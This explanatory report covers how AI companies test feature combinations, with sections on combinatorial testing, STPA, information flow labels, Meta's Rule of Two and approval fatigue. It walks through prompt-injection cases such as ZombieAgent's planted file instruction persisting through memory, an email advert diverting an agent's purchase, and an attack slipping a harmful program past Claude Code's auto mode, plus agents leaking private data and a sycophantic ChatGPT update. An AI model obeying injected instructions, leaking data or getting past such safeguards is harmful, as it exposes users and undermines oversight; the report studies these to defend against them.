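Testing pairs makes sense only if most faults need no more than two conditions. For example, a fault that occurs in a microwave oven only at high power and a cooking time of 20 minutes needs two. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examines 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compares them with earlier studies. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) gives the NASA percentages and adds a test on part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

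| Software | Evidence | Faults that pairs would reveal | What the others needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | 97% | At most four conditions |
| NASA data system | 329 error reports | 93% | Three conditions in most cases |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | Public bug reports | Over 70% | At most six conditions |
| Collision-avoidance module | 41 versions with planted faults | 53% | At most five conditions |

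No fault in the 2004 review needed more than six conditions to trigger it. The method is appealing because a tester who covered every combination of six settings would have caught them all. But Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in a longer guide also called *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, warn that testing only pairs may miss 10–40% of bugs or more.

Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. Some browser and server reports were also unclear, and the researchers may have counted too many conditions in them.

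Much of this research took place at NIST, the US standards institute. Its web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the pattern the "interaction rule" and says the method isn't guaranteed to find every defect.

### Whether the pattern holds for language models

Kuhn and colleagues attached two conditions to their argument: each variable should have only a few possible values, and the software should not depend on complicated sequences of events. On/off features meet the first condition, but a user's request can be any text. Memory does not meet the second, because an earlier conversation can change a later one.

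The rule probably carries over best to the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that attaches marks, checks permissions and sends text to filters. Several failures described earlier, including the Samsung erasers and the Google keys, needed only two features. But these examples are a biased sample, because simple combinations are the easiest to find and explain.

The idea that most failures involve few factors is less certain for trained refusals. Visible tools, retrieved documents and a long conversation might each weaken a refusal slightly, without any two being enough to cause a failure. Zhang and colleagues also found failures that needed three updates. *TestifAI* (2026), which concerns deep learning systems, treats the idea as an assumption of its method. It also points out that covering some combinations doesn't predict how a model will behave under untested ones.

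Recent studies that apply combinatorial methods to language models mostly vary the input, not the product's features. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, changed the order of the answers in multiple-choice questions. Four answers have 24 possible orders, but six are enough to put any three answers in every order relative to one another. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, on 1,467 questions in these six orders and found many inconsistent responses. For some questions, at least half of the reordered versions produced a different choice.

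Other studies consider combinations of prompt properties. *ASTRAL* (2025) measures how widely a set of safety prompts covers these properties and proposes combinatorial testing to pick a smaller set. *STELLAR* (2026) had too many properties to cover every combination. It compares a search for failing inputs with a method that covers combinations of four properties.

How testers define a factor determines what their tests cover. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, distinguishes between treating each altered image as a single setting and recording the type and strength of the alteration separately. The second approach allows smaller arrays, but they guarantee less coverage. *M³-Test* also judges a set of tests by the failures it reveals, because earlier research on neural networks found that greater coverage doesn't always reveal more failures. In the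 invented assistant, a single "memory on" setting doesn't distinguish between saving a fact and using one. Splitting it in two would add a feature to the array, which would still need only seven configurations.

In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing combinations of features. Their program lists sequences of tool calls that an ordinary user might cause and ways each sequence could go wrong. For example, a search might return two people with the same name, and the agent could send money to one of them without asking. To see what three existing test sets had missed, they turned each set's cases into short safety rules and gave them to the agent. The agent still behaved unsafely in more than 20% of the new cases.

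That share reflects more than missing tests, because an agent can also ignore a rule that covers the case. The main experiments used small, older models, and another model judged the results. Still, the method needs only a description of the tools, so a company could run it before a new connector has any users.

### Cheap screening from telephony

Telephone engineers faced the same growth in combinations and looked for quick ways to discard harmless ones. Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, described each service by who triggers it and how it changes a connection. In this notation, the parent's call screening and the friend's call forwarding look like this:

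Forwarding, triggered by the friend's line: (home, friend) → (home, blocked number)

Screening, triggered by the home line: (home, blocked number) → (home, announcement)

The first line ends with the same connection that starts the second. A program can detect this match without information about how either service works internally, so it flags the pair for a person to examine.

The program used six such rules. More than half of its flags came from the simplest rule, which looks for two services that the same person triggers on the same connection. Others look for endless loops or a returned call that another service then diverts.

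Kolberg and Magill tried the method on twelve services, which gave 66 pairs, the same number as in the invented assistant. Because the people in a call can swap roles, the pairs produced 1,026 situations. The program flagged 95 of them, about 9%, and finished almost instantly. A closer study found no interaction among the situations the program had discarded.

That perfect score came from well-known services, chosen because the researchers already knew how they interacted. The descriptions also leave out time, so call waiting and automatic callback look identical. They don't cover conference calls, the contents of screening lists, or any problem that arises only when three services interact.

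The program also flags interactions that some customers may want, such as a forwarded call that ends in someone else's voicemail. Calder and colleagues found that screening followed by detailed analysis had become the preferred approach, but that few studies had tested such methods at industrial scale.

An AI company could describe each feature by its input and output. Image generation turns text into a picture, the eraser turns one picture into another, and export sends a picture out of the product. A program would then flag image generation with the eraser, and the eraser with export, because the first feature's output is the second's input.

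Screening pairs of features for shared data works less well when the features add text to the model's input. Web search, memory, uploaded files and the mailbox all do this, so the screen would flag every pair of them. Among those pairs, a company could prioritize the ones in which one feature reads private data and the other can send information out.

### When there are too many combinations to test

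The number of complete configurations doubles with each added on/off feature, so it soon exceeds what any company can test. The other counts grow much more slowly. A thirteenth feature would give the invented assistant eight more cells and twelve more pairs. The covering array would stay at seven configurations for up to 15 features, and eight would be enough for up to 35.

Combinations of three are also manageable when features are only on or off. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker cover every combination of three among ten on/off settings in 13 tests, compared with 1,024 to try everything. The number of tests rises faster when each feature has more settings. With 20 features and five settings each, covering combinations of three takes 444 tests with their software, and covering combinations of four takes 3,019. If each test needs 300 runs, the larger set would take about 900,000 runs for a single safeguard.

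A company with little time can start by testing the new feature against every old safeguard. For the eraser, this means eight cells and at most 2,400 runs with all the other features on. The company can then test the pairs of features that share data or output. In the invented assistant, only file upload, image generation, shared links and file export handle pictures, so the eraser's pairs with those four features come first. Its other seven pairs can wait for the full array.

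This order would probably find the most obvious failures early, but it depends on people knowing what each feature affects. Old features need the same attention as new ones. If the eraser had been in the product for years and the visible mark were new, the company would need to test the mark against all twelve features.

### What the audit would have caught

On Samsung's phone, the combination that needed testing was Object Eraser with the visible stamp, and a tester could have checked it by erasing one logo. On Nikon's camera, it was multiple exposure with the signature. The camera should sign only scenes it has photographed, and a tester who loaded a frame from another camera would have seen it break this rule.

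The Lockdown Mode bypass is harder to catch. Its table cell pairs the HTML preview with the rule that data can't leave, and an engineer could reasonably have entered "applies" because the preview ran in a sandbox. A simple test would have seemed to confirm that entry, and only a tester who tried several ways to open a window would have found the gap. The table can show security staff which combination to examine, but they still have to look for ways an attacker could get around the safeguard.

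The audit would probably have missed the ZombieAgent attack. A covering array would have included a configuration with file upload, memory and a mailbox connector all turned on, but the failure depended on the order in which ChatGPT used them across separate chats. Tests that each start with a new chat and an empty memory would have passed every time. Arrays that vary the order of events, like the one Chandrasekaran and colleagues used for answer choices, could help. A tester would still have to plant an instruction in the file and carry memory over between chats.

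## Hazard analysis and rules on which features may run together

Hazard analysis starts from a product's design. An analyst asks what must never happen and works backwards to the actions that could cause it, which can reveal a danger in the design before anyone builds it. Testing requires a working product and shows only what happened in the configurations and orders of events that somebody tried.

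Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that testing alone can't give enough assurance for agents in safety-critical work, because nobody can list every failure in advance. Some facts also emerge only while the agent is working. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. Software can check the plan against the house rules before the robot sets off, but it can detect only later that one room is off limits because of a clinical procedure. A hazard analysis therefore has to produce rules that the product enforces as it runs, as well as a list of fixes to make before launch.

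### The steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004. Engineers use it for aircraft and self-driving cars, among other things. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, trace it to the idea that most accidents in complex software begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. That makes it a natural fit for feature interactions. The analyst works through five steps:

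1. List the losses, which are outcomes that people can't accept.
2. List the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss.
3. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each action and what information they get back.
4. Find the unsafe control actions, which are the ways each action could create a hazard.
5. Look for the causes of each unsafe action, and write a constraint that prevents it.

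### A calendar agent with three harmless tools

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent has tools to list events, change an event and send email. In the paper's example, a user adds an appointment at noon the next day to treat a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment overlaps with a work meeting with Bob, so the agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then emails Bob about the change and mentions the appointment.

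Nobody attacked the agent, and every tool worked as intended. The leak requires both the tool that reads the calendar and the tool that sends email, so it meets the rough test for a feature interaction.

Doshi and colleagues begin with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so one loss is the exposure of private information. Bob values timely news, so another loss is hearing about the change too late. The rest of the analysis could look like this:

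| Step | Calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Hazards | An email contains details of an event that the recipient isn't attending; a meeting has moved and an attendee doesn't know |
| Control structure | The user approves the new time, and the model chooses the tools and writes the email |
| Causes | The model has read both events, the appointment explains the change, and nothing marks its title as private |

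For unsafe control actions, STPA has the analyst ask four standard questions about every action. Applied to the email tool, they produce these answers:

| Question | Possible answer for the email tool |
|---|---|
| What if the action doesn't happen? | Bob arrives at noon and finds nobody there |
| What if it does happen? | Bob learns about the appointment |
| What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? | Bob gets a new time before the user has agreed to it |
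| What if it stops too soon or goes on too long? | The agent tells the first of five attendees and no one else |

The fixed questions make an analyst who is thinking about privacy consider missed meetings too. The question about order is especially useful for AI products. It might have exposed the gap in OpenAI's rule, which barred using memory after a connector but not a connector after memory.

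Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements. For privacy, emails about a changed event may include only essential details, such as its time, place and title, and no personal reasons unless the user authorises them. For notification, the agent must promptly tell all other attendees whenever it changes an event.

### From requirements to rules that software can enforce

A model could interpret those requirements differently each time, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into exact rules. Details of an event are private to its attendees, and anything derived from those details is at least as private. After each change, the agent must send one email to every attendee.

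This privacy rule keeps the appointment's title from Bob, whatever the title is, because he isn't on the list of attendees. Applying it requires no judgement about medicine. A content filter would have to classify the title as sensitive from its wording, and might get it wrong.

Software outside the model checks each tool call against four kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
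| Block | Stops an unacceptable flow of data or sequence of actions | Private event details can't go into an email |
| Require | Makes an action compulsory | Every attendee gets an email after a change |
| Allow | Lets a safe action go ahead without a question | The first notification after a change needs no approval |
| Confirm | Asks the user about a doubtful action | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

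The rules can conflict with each other, just as features can. The most cautious option in the paper blocks all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, so this rule would also block the notifications that attendees need. Hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email would keep them out of the email and still let the agent notify attendees.

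To check the rules, Doshi and colleagues described the agent in Alloy, a logical language that lets a program search a system's possible behaviour. They defined a leak as private data reaching a tool that isn't authorised to receive it. Without the rules, the search quickly found a sequence that put private data in an outgoing email. With them, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants.

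Alloy tries every sequence up to a chosen length, so the result rules out leaks only within that length and only for the tools in the description. The result also covers only the design, because Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules in a working agent.

### How completely STPA finds hazards

A formal search can only look for hazards that someone has thought of, so what it finds depends heavily on the analyst. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst considers how each component could fail. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

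Three groups of seven students analysed the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used a different method for each system and listed the safety requirements it found.

| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
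| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The 44% comes from a column of shares that add up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement was counted again each time another group reported it. If so, the column compares how much each method produced, not what fraction of the real hazards anyone found. The share of types is more informative, and on that measure STPA was only modestly ahead of FMEA. The experiment produced only nine group reports, mostly from people with little experience of safety analysis.

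Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study by Leveson and others, in which STPA found hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the standard aviation process had omitted, many of them involving software or people. This supports using STPA for such hazards, which FMEA handles worst. But Leveson invented STPA, so the students' results are more independent.

Neither comparison involved an AI product. There is good reason to expect STPA to do better than FMEA on feature interactions, because FMEA examines how each component could fail, which reveals little about problems with a calendar agent whose components all worked. But nobody appears to have measured the difference.

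STPA also takes a lot of work. In experiments by Tetteh and colleagues, the analysis of one system contained between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions. Their tool has a language model draft the analysis. The tool creates an empty entry for each combination of a control action and a type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill in the entry or explain why it doesn't apply.

When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of strong models recovered 18 of the 21 safety principles that the team had set for such tools, and a weaker pair recovered 12. A keyword search counted a principle as recovered if the text mentioned it, even if the analysis behind it was poor. The empty entries help catch omissions inside the control structure, but the tool can't create an entry for a feature missing from the description, so a person who knows the product still has to check for missing features.

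### How labels follow data through an assistant

The calendar agent's privacy rule requires software to identify private data and track it through the model. Information flow control does this with labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes integrity labels, which record whether data comes from a trusted source, and confidentiality labels, which record who may read it.

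When the model produces something new from data x and y, the software combines their labels and keeps the stricter result:

label(new) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

For integrity, trusted and untrusted data together count as untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read both inputs may read the output. In the calendar example:

Appointment: {user}

Meeting: {user, Bob}

Text based on both: {user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}

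Before the email tool runs, the software compares the recipient with the label. Bob isn't on it, so the software blocks the call or asks the user. Zhang and colleagues' monitor needs a record of each dangerous combination, but this check needs only the labels and a rule for the email tool.

A language model mixes everything it reads, so the software usually can't tell which input influenced which word. The safe assumption is that every input influenced every word. In the calendar example, the software would then block even the harmless message "our meeting has moved to 3 pm", because the model had also read the appointment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats how finely to label a model's input as one of the main unsolved problems.

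CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in 2025, and Microsoft's FIDES reduce this problem for untrusted data. The model that plans the task receives only a placeholder for an untrusted tool result, which it can pass to another tool or to a second, isolated model. In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what a tool returns. FIDES lets the planning model open a placeholder, but everything the model does afterwards counts as influenced by untrusted data.

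Rules designed to stop prompt injection can miss accidents. Kolluri and colleagues' rule allows an email if all its recipients may read the contents, or if the agent decided to send it in a trusted context. The exception for trusted contexts lets users share their own data on purpose. But if the calendar's entries count as trusted, the exception would also allow the email to Bob. Doshi and colleagues object that most research on information flow control for agents covers only injected instructions, and their example shows why that is too narrow.

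### How many tasks the agents still complete

Earlier systems of this kind reduced the task completion rate by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Kolluri and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because the protected agent works without human help, while the unprotected one would, in practice, need a person to approve its important actions. They therefore measured how many tasks an agent could finish without approvals. Their system, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by giving the planning model information about the labels and rules so it can account for them in its plans.

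| Agent, using OpenAI's o3-mini | Tasks completed without human approval |
|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Labels and rules only | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

With approvals allowed and a different model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of the tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%. PRUDENTIA needed 19 approvals across the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 37.

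On WASP, a test in which agents use imitations of Reddit and GitLab, planted instructions diverted unprotected agents in 15–61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. PRUDENTIA blocked all of these attacks and never needed approval. But the tasks were easy for it because the user asked only for a comment or an upvote, which the agent could do without reading what strangers had written.

Researchers report small losses or even gains with newer systems. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tracks individual records. In one example, a customer asks an agent to buy a shirt again, and an advertisement in an email tells it to buy diet pills too. The second purchase looks like any other, but the software blocks it because the product number came from the email and not from the customer's order history. The software then tells the agent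 which rule it broke and where to find a permitted product.

Across four test sets, this system cut the success rate of attacks from 30–74% to 0.2–14%, and task success rose by up to 12.7%. Explaining why a step was blocked probably helps, because the agent can correct that step and carry on. The results depend on rules that a language model mostly wrote from a few examples, and Summers and colleagues acknowledge that some may misstate the original safety requirement.

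*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which labels each record with its owner and checks every attempt to write or share something. In tests against outsiders who tried to talk an assistant into revealing private data, FlowSeal leaked 0–3.3% of the protected items. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

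Both systems still rely partly on AI judgement. FlowSeal has a separate model compare a draft with the protected records, and one rule in *Environment Steering* uses a model to check whether a file contains a secret key. Ordinary software guarantees that these checks run, but the model can still give the wrong answer.

### Labels that are missing or wrong

In these experiments, researchers supplied the labels and rules. In a product, the labels often have to come from the tools, and other companies make many of those tools. The Model Context Protocol has only a few optional hints about what a tool does, and an agent can't rely on them because the protocol advises treating tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool be required to declare what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. If a value is "unsure", the system could ask the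 user.

Compulsory labels could still be false. A company can check its own tools, but an unknown developer's tool in an open marketplace might label private data as public. Doshi and colleagues suggest limiting business agents to tools that come from trusted vendors or have certified labels, which would also keep out many harmless tools. Correct labels also work only if software acts on them. The emails in the Copilot case were labelled correctly, but Copilot summarised them anyway.

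Commercial developers can already use information flow control. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES became part of the company's Agent Framework in May 2026, and its labels spread automatically through tool calls. The framework provides the tracking software, but developers still have to decide what counts as private.

### Simpler rules for combining features

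A company can also restrict features directly, without tracking data. Four simple rules would have prevented or limited several of the failures described so far, though each has a weakness.

| Rule | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid two features in one session | One feature reads private data and the other sends information out | Data can pass into a later session |
| Let the stricter setting win | Two settings disagree about the same data | It gives no answer when the safeguards protect different things |
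| Re-apply a safeguard after every edit | Warnings and labels on files | It can certify altered content as genuine |
| Keep new features off in protected modes until someone reviews them | Children's accounts and high-security modes | Useful features arrive later, and the review can miss a flaw |

Forbidding two features from running together is easy to explain and test, but it also blocks every harmless use of the pair. The ban has to apply whichever feature is used first, and it has to cover anything that outlasts the session, as OpenAI's separation of connectors and memory showed.

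When two settings conflict, applying the stricter one works well if one is plainly stricter, as Lockdown Mode is. Neither zero data retention nor misuse detection is stricter overall, so when they conflict, somebody has to decide which harm matters more.

Software can safely re-apply a warning like Samsung's stamp after further edits, because it remains true that AI has edited the picture. But those edits may make a signature that vouches for the picture, like Nikon's, false, so the software should withhold it unless it can verify the new version.

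A list of permitted features in Grok's kids mode would keep new features off until someone reviewed them, putting the burden on the company instead of its most vulnerable users. Anthropic took a similar approach with enterprise customers in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The mode stayed optional for enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

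### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits three properties at once. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta gives three examples of how to limit one property:

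| Agent | What it needs | What the developer limits |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Web pages and the user's private data | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent opens only addresses from trusted sources |
| Research assistant | Web pages and contact with any site | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
| Internal coding agent | Company systems and the power to change them | A filter admits data only from approved authors |

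With the rule, the maker of the invented assistant from the audit could classify its twelve features once instead of judging all 66 pairs. The mailbox connector has all three properties by itself, because it reads strangers' messages, holds private ones and can send replies.

Meta adapted the idea from *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for programmers working on Chromium, the software behind the Chrome browser. Under the guideline, code should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. *The Rule Of 2* also states that a lot of existing code violates the rule. An AI company that applied Meta's version to an old product would probably also start with a long list of exceptions.

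In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's rule. His "lethal trifecta" covers only data theft, while Meta's rule also covers harmful changes. He also cites a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere got past twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them more than 90% of the time. If such defences are that unreliable against a determined attacker, it makes sense to limit what a deceived agent can do.

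Willison soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things as "safe", even though it can cause harm without any private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public website could follow an instruction in a comment to delete pages. He conceded that an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

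Another weakness of Meta's rule is that it applies only within one session. It doesn't make clear whether saving a memory counts as changing something, or whether a memory based on a stranger's file counts as untrustworthy input in later sessions. If neither counts, an agent could follow the rule in every session and still be open to an attack like ZombieAgent.

The rule also permits the calendar agent if the user made all the entries, because the agent then has private data and can send email but reads nothing untrustworthy. Meta says the rule doesn't sufficiently protect against an agent's own mistakes, so a company that follows it still needs an analysis like the one by Doshi and colleagues.

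### When people approve almost everything

Many of these designs end by asking the user for approval. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that Meta's rule shifts the burden to users in this way. Evidence from Claude Code supports the objection, since its users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks and the company secretly replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

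Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. People may take more care with their own files than in a test environment, and Anthropic had an interest in justifying a new product. Even so, a safeguard that depends on a person's fiftieth approval is weak. The finding also weakens the security results for PRUDENTIA on AgentDojo, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would stop every harmful action the software referred to them.

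Asking users fewer, broader questions may work better. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. PRUDENTIA can similarly ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains ten tasks, the user checks the email once instead of approving ten actions, which saves effort but means one careless answer lets all ten through.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. But it can create new problems. Willison describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that got a harmful program past auto mode. In a few runs, Claude detected the program and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode blocked that command, so one safeguard defeated another. Analysts using STPA ask what happens if an action doesn't take place. They can ask the same about safeguards,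 which here would have meant asking what happens when the classifier blocks a repair.

Rehberger and Willison both recommend running unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. That requirement also means a new feature can't reach anything outside the sandbox until someone decides it should.

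## What AI companies check before launch and what the law requires

AI companies publish far more about how they test new models than about how they test new features. Their main launch document is the system card, a report on a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. But a company can add an image eraser or a mailbox connector without changing the model, so the public may see no safety report on the new combination.

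### What OpenAI tested before releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of the model alone and tests with other parts of the product switched on.

| Test | What was switched on |
|---|---|
| Difficult requests based on real conversations | The model without system-level safeguards |
| Conversations about self-harm and violence | The model, with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations |
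| Jailbreaks | The model without the safeguards used in production |
| Requests from users under 18 | The teenage protections |
| Requests that call for action | In some chats, plugins through which the model can act |

OpenAI runs many of these tests on the bare model to make sure that the model's own behaviour is acceptable. This is sensible, because a good content filter could otherwise hide a model that rarely refuses. The company acknowledges that its jailbreak tests measure only "one layer" of protection. With a filter behind the model, the chance that harmful material gets through is:

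P(harm) = P(model fails) × P(filter misses it, given that the model failed)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and a filter catches 95% of those failures. About 0.5% of harmful requests would then get through. If a new feature bypasses the filter, 10% would get through. The model's refusal rate is the same in both cases, so testing the model alone can't detect the bypass.

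The tests with plugins come closer to the finished product. They cover the model's actions as well as its final answer, so they could catch a model that refuses a request in words but carries it out anyway. But the card groups all chats with plugins into one category, so it doesn't show whether a particular plugin weakens a particular safeguard.

OpenAI has also retired two older prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models score too close to the maximum. It now uses an automated attacker, and resistance to instructions hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The retired tests no longer help compare recent models, but they could still show whether a new connector has broken something. OpenAI already reuses old jailbreaks in this way, to check that past weaknesses have not returned.

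### How Anthropic carries results from one model to another

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. For the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, and concluded that Fable's level would be similar because both used the same underlying model.

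That assumption is reasonable when the main difference is an added safeguard. It would be riskier if one form had different tools or split tasks into parts, which changed some models' safety scores considerably in Gringras's tests.

Anthropic also compares different models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. It also says Anthropic found no new worrying alignment properties in Opus 5.

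Comparing models' capabilities makes sense for dangers that grow with those capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, but it does little to detect risks from feature interactions. Google's published Maps keys could open private files regardless of how capable Gemini was, and a weaker model with a mailbox connector can leak more than a stronger model without one.

### Whether a new feature counts as a launch

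OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft each have a safety framework, a policy on which models need extra testing or protection against severe harm. In the versions published in 2025, the triggers for a review were:

| Framework | What triggers a review |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A new frontier model, a large gain in capability, or a change such as "significant new features" that makes earlier reports unreliable |
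| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | The first outside release of a frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or much better performance |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A notably more capable model, or six months of accumulated improvements in drawing out a model's abilities |
| Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework | Signs of advanced capability in weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy |

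Only OpenAI's trigger for a review mentions features, and OpenAI itself decides whether a feature makes its earlier reports unreliable. A new tool could also trigger a review under the other frameworks if it made a model much more capable. But all four frameworks concern severe harms. An eraser that removes a label would not trigger a review under any of them, because the label has nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

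OpenAI sometimes publishes safety information about a new product that uses an existing model. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, it added an appendix to Astra's system card about dots, a set of always-on agents built on the same model. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's list of system cards, also includes a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6 that covers safeguards and image provenance. Most entries on the list are about models, and no public rule determines which features get a card.

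Companies probably also run unpublished privacy and security reviews. Nikon's footnotes and Apple's list of what Lockdown Mode restricts show that both companies had considered some combinations of features. Customers can't tell which other combinations companies have examined.

### What the guidance on red teaming covers

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) advises testers to start with what a system can do and where people will use it, and not to look only at the model. In one of its examples, a test of the AI model would have missed an outdated component in a video-processing application. The component allowed a malicious video to make the server contact addresses on its internal network.

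In another example, Microsoft's team connected a language model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software to see whether the combined system could run a scam by voice. The language model alone could only have written the script. This is close to testing a feature interaction, but the team chose the combination to test for a particular harm. The paper has nothing like a coverage table showing which combinations nobody has tried.

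The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published guidance on evaluating safeguards in 2025. It asks developers to:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve.
2. Describe the safeguards they plan to use.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient.
4. Plan how to reassess them after launch.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are enough.

The first step could expose the problem with call screening, where a rule about dialled numbers seemed to work until someone stated what the parent wanted. The fourth step could cover new features if the developer reassessed whenever it added one. But the guidance concerns misuse, so it is less useful when an ordinary user crops off a label or a customer's assistant summarises a confidential email.

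### Who found the documented faults

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report faults, partly make up for gaps in companies' own tests. Google's AI bug bounty programme, launched in October 2025, has a similar scope to OpenAI's. It pays for reports of leaked data and unauthorised actions but directs reports of jailbreaks to ordinary product feedback.

Under these rules, a researcher has a good chance of being paid for showing that one feature defeats another's privacy protection, as in the ZombieAgent attack. Payment is less certain for showing that an eraser removes a label, because nobody gains access to data and no agent does anything harmful.

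Reporters can also struggle to get a fault accepted even when it falls within a programme's scope, as Truffle Security found when it reported the Google keys. A programme could reduce this problem by asking them which promise to users the combination of features breaks, as well as which component is faulty.

Most of the faults described so far came to light through people outside the company responsible.

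| Fault | Who found it | Time from discovery or first report |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's eraser removed the AI stamp | Journalists | About two years until Samsung merged the erasers |
| Nikon's camera signed another camera's picture | A photographer | One day to suspend the service, which was still off a year later |
| ChatGPT became sycophantic | Users and OpenAI | About two days to withdraw the update |
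| Copilot summarised labelled emails | Customers | 20 days until a repair was reaching customers, and 34 until its planned completion |
| Maps keys opened Gemini files | Truffle Security | 21 days until Google was blocking exposed keys, and 210 until it rejected all unrestricted ones |
| ZombieAgent used memory and connectors to leak data | Radware | 81 days |

Companies may find such faults more often than this suggests, because they can repair the ones they find before launch without telling anyone. OpenAI had independently found the problem behind one leak from ChatGPT's code sandbox.

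Public records of incidents can be unreliable too. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the ZombieAgent case as a theft of users' data. An AI system generated the entry's summary, and no such theft has been documented. Anyone using such entries to estimate how often feature interactions cause harm would count a researcher's demonstration as a real loss.

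### Laws on severe risks from powerful models

No law in the European Union or California seems to require companies to test features in combination, but some rules reach particular cases.

| Rule | When it applies | Does it cover feature interactions? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules and code of practice for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 | Sometimes, if the risk is severe |
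| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Only if they affect catastrophic risk |
| EU duty to mark AI content | Since 2 August 2026 for new systems | Indirectly, because marks must be robust |
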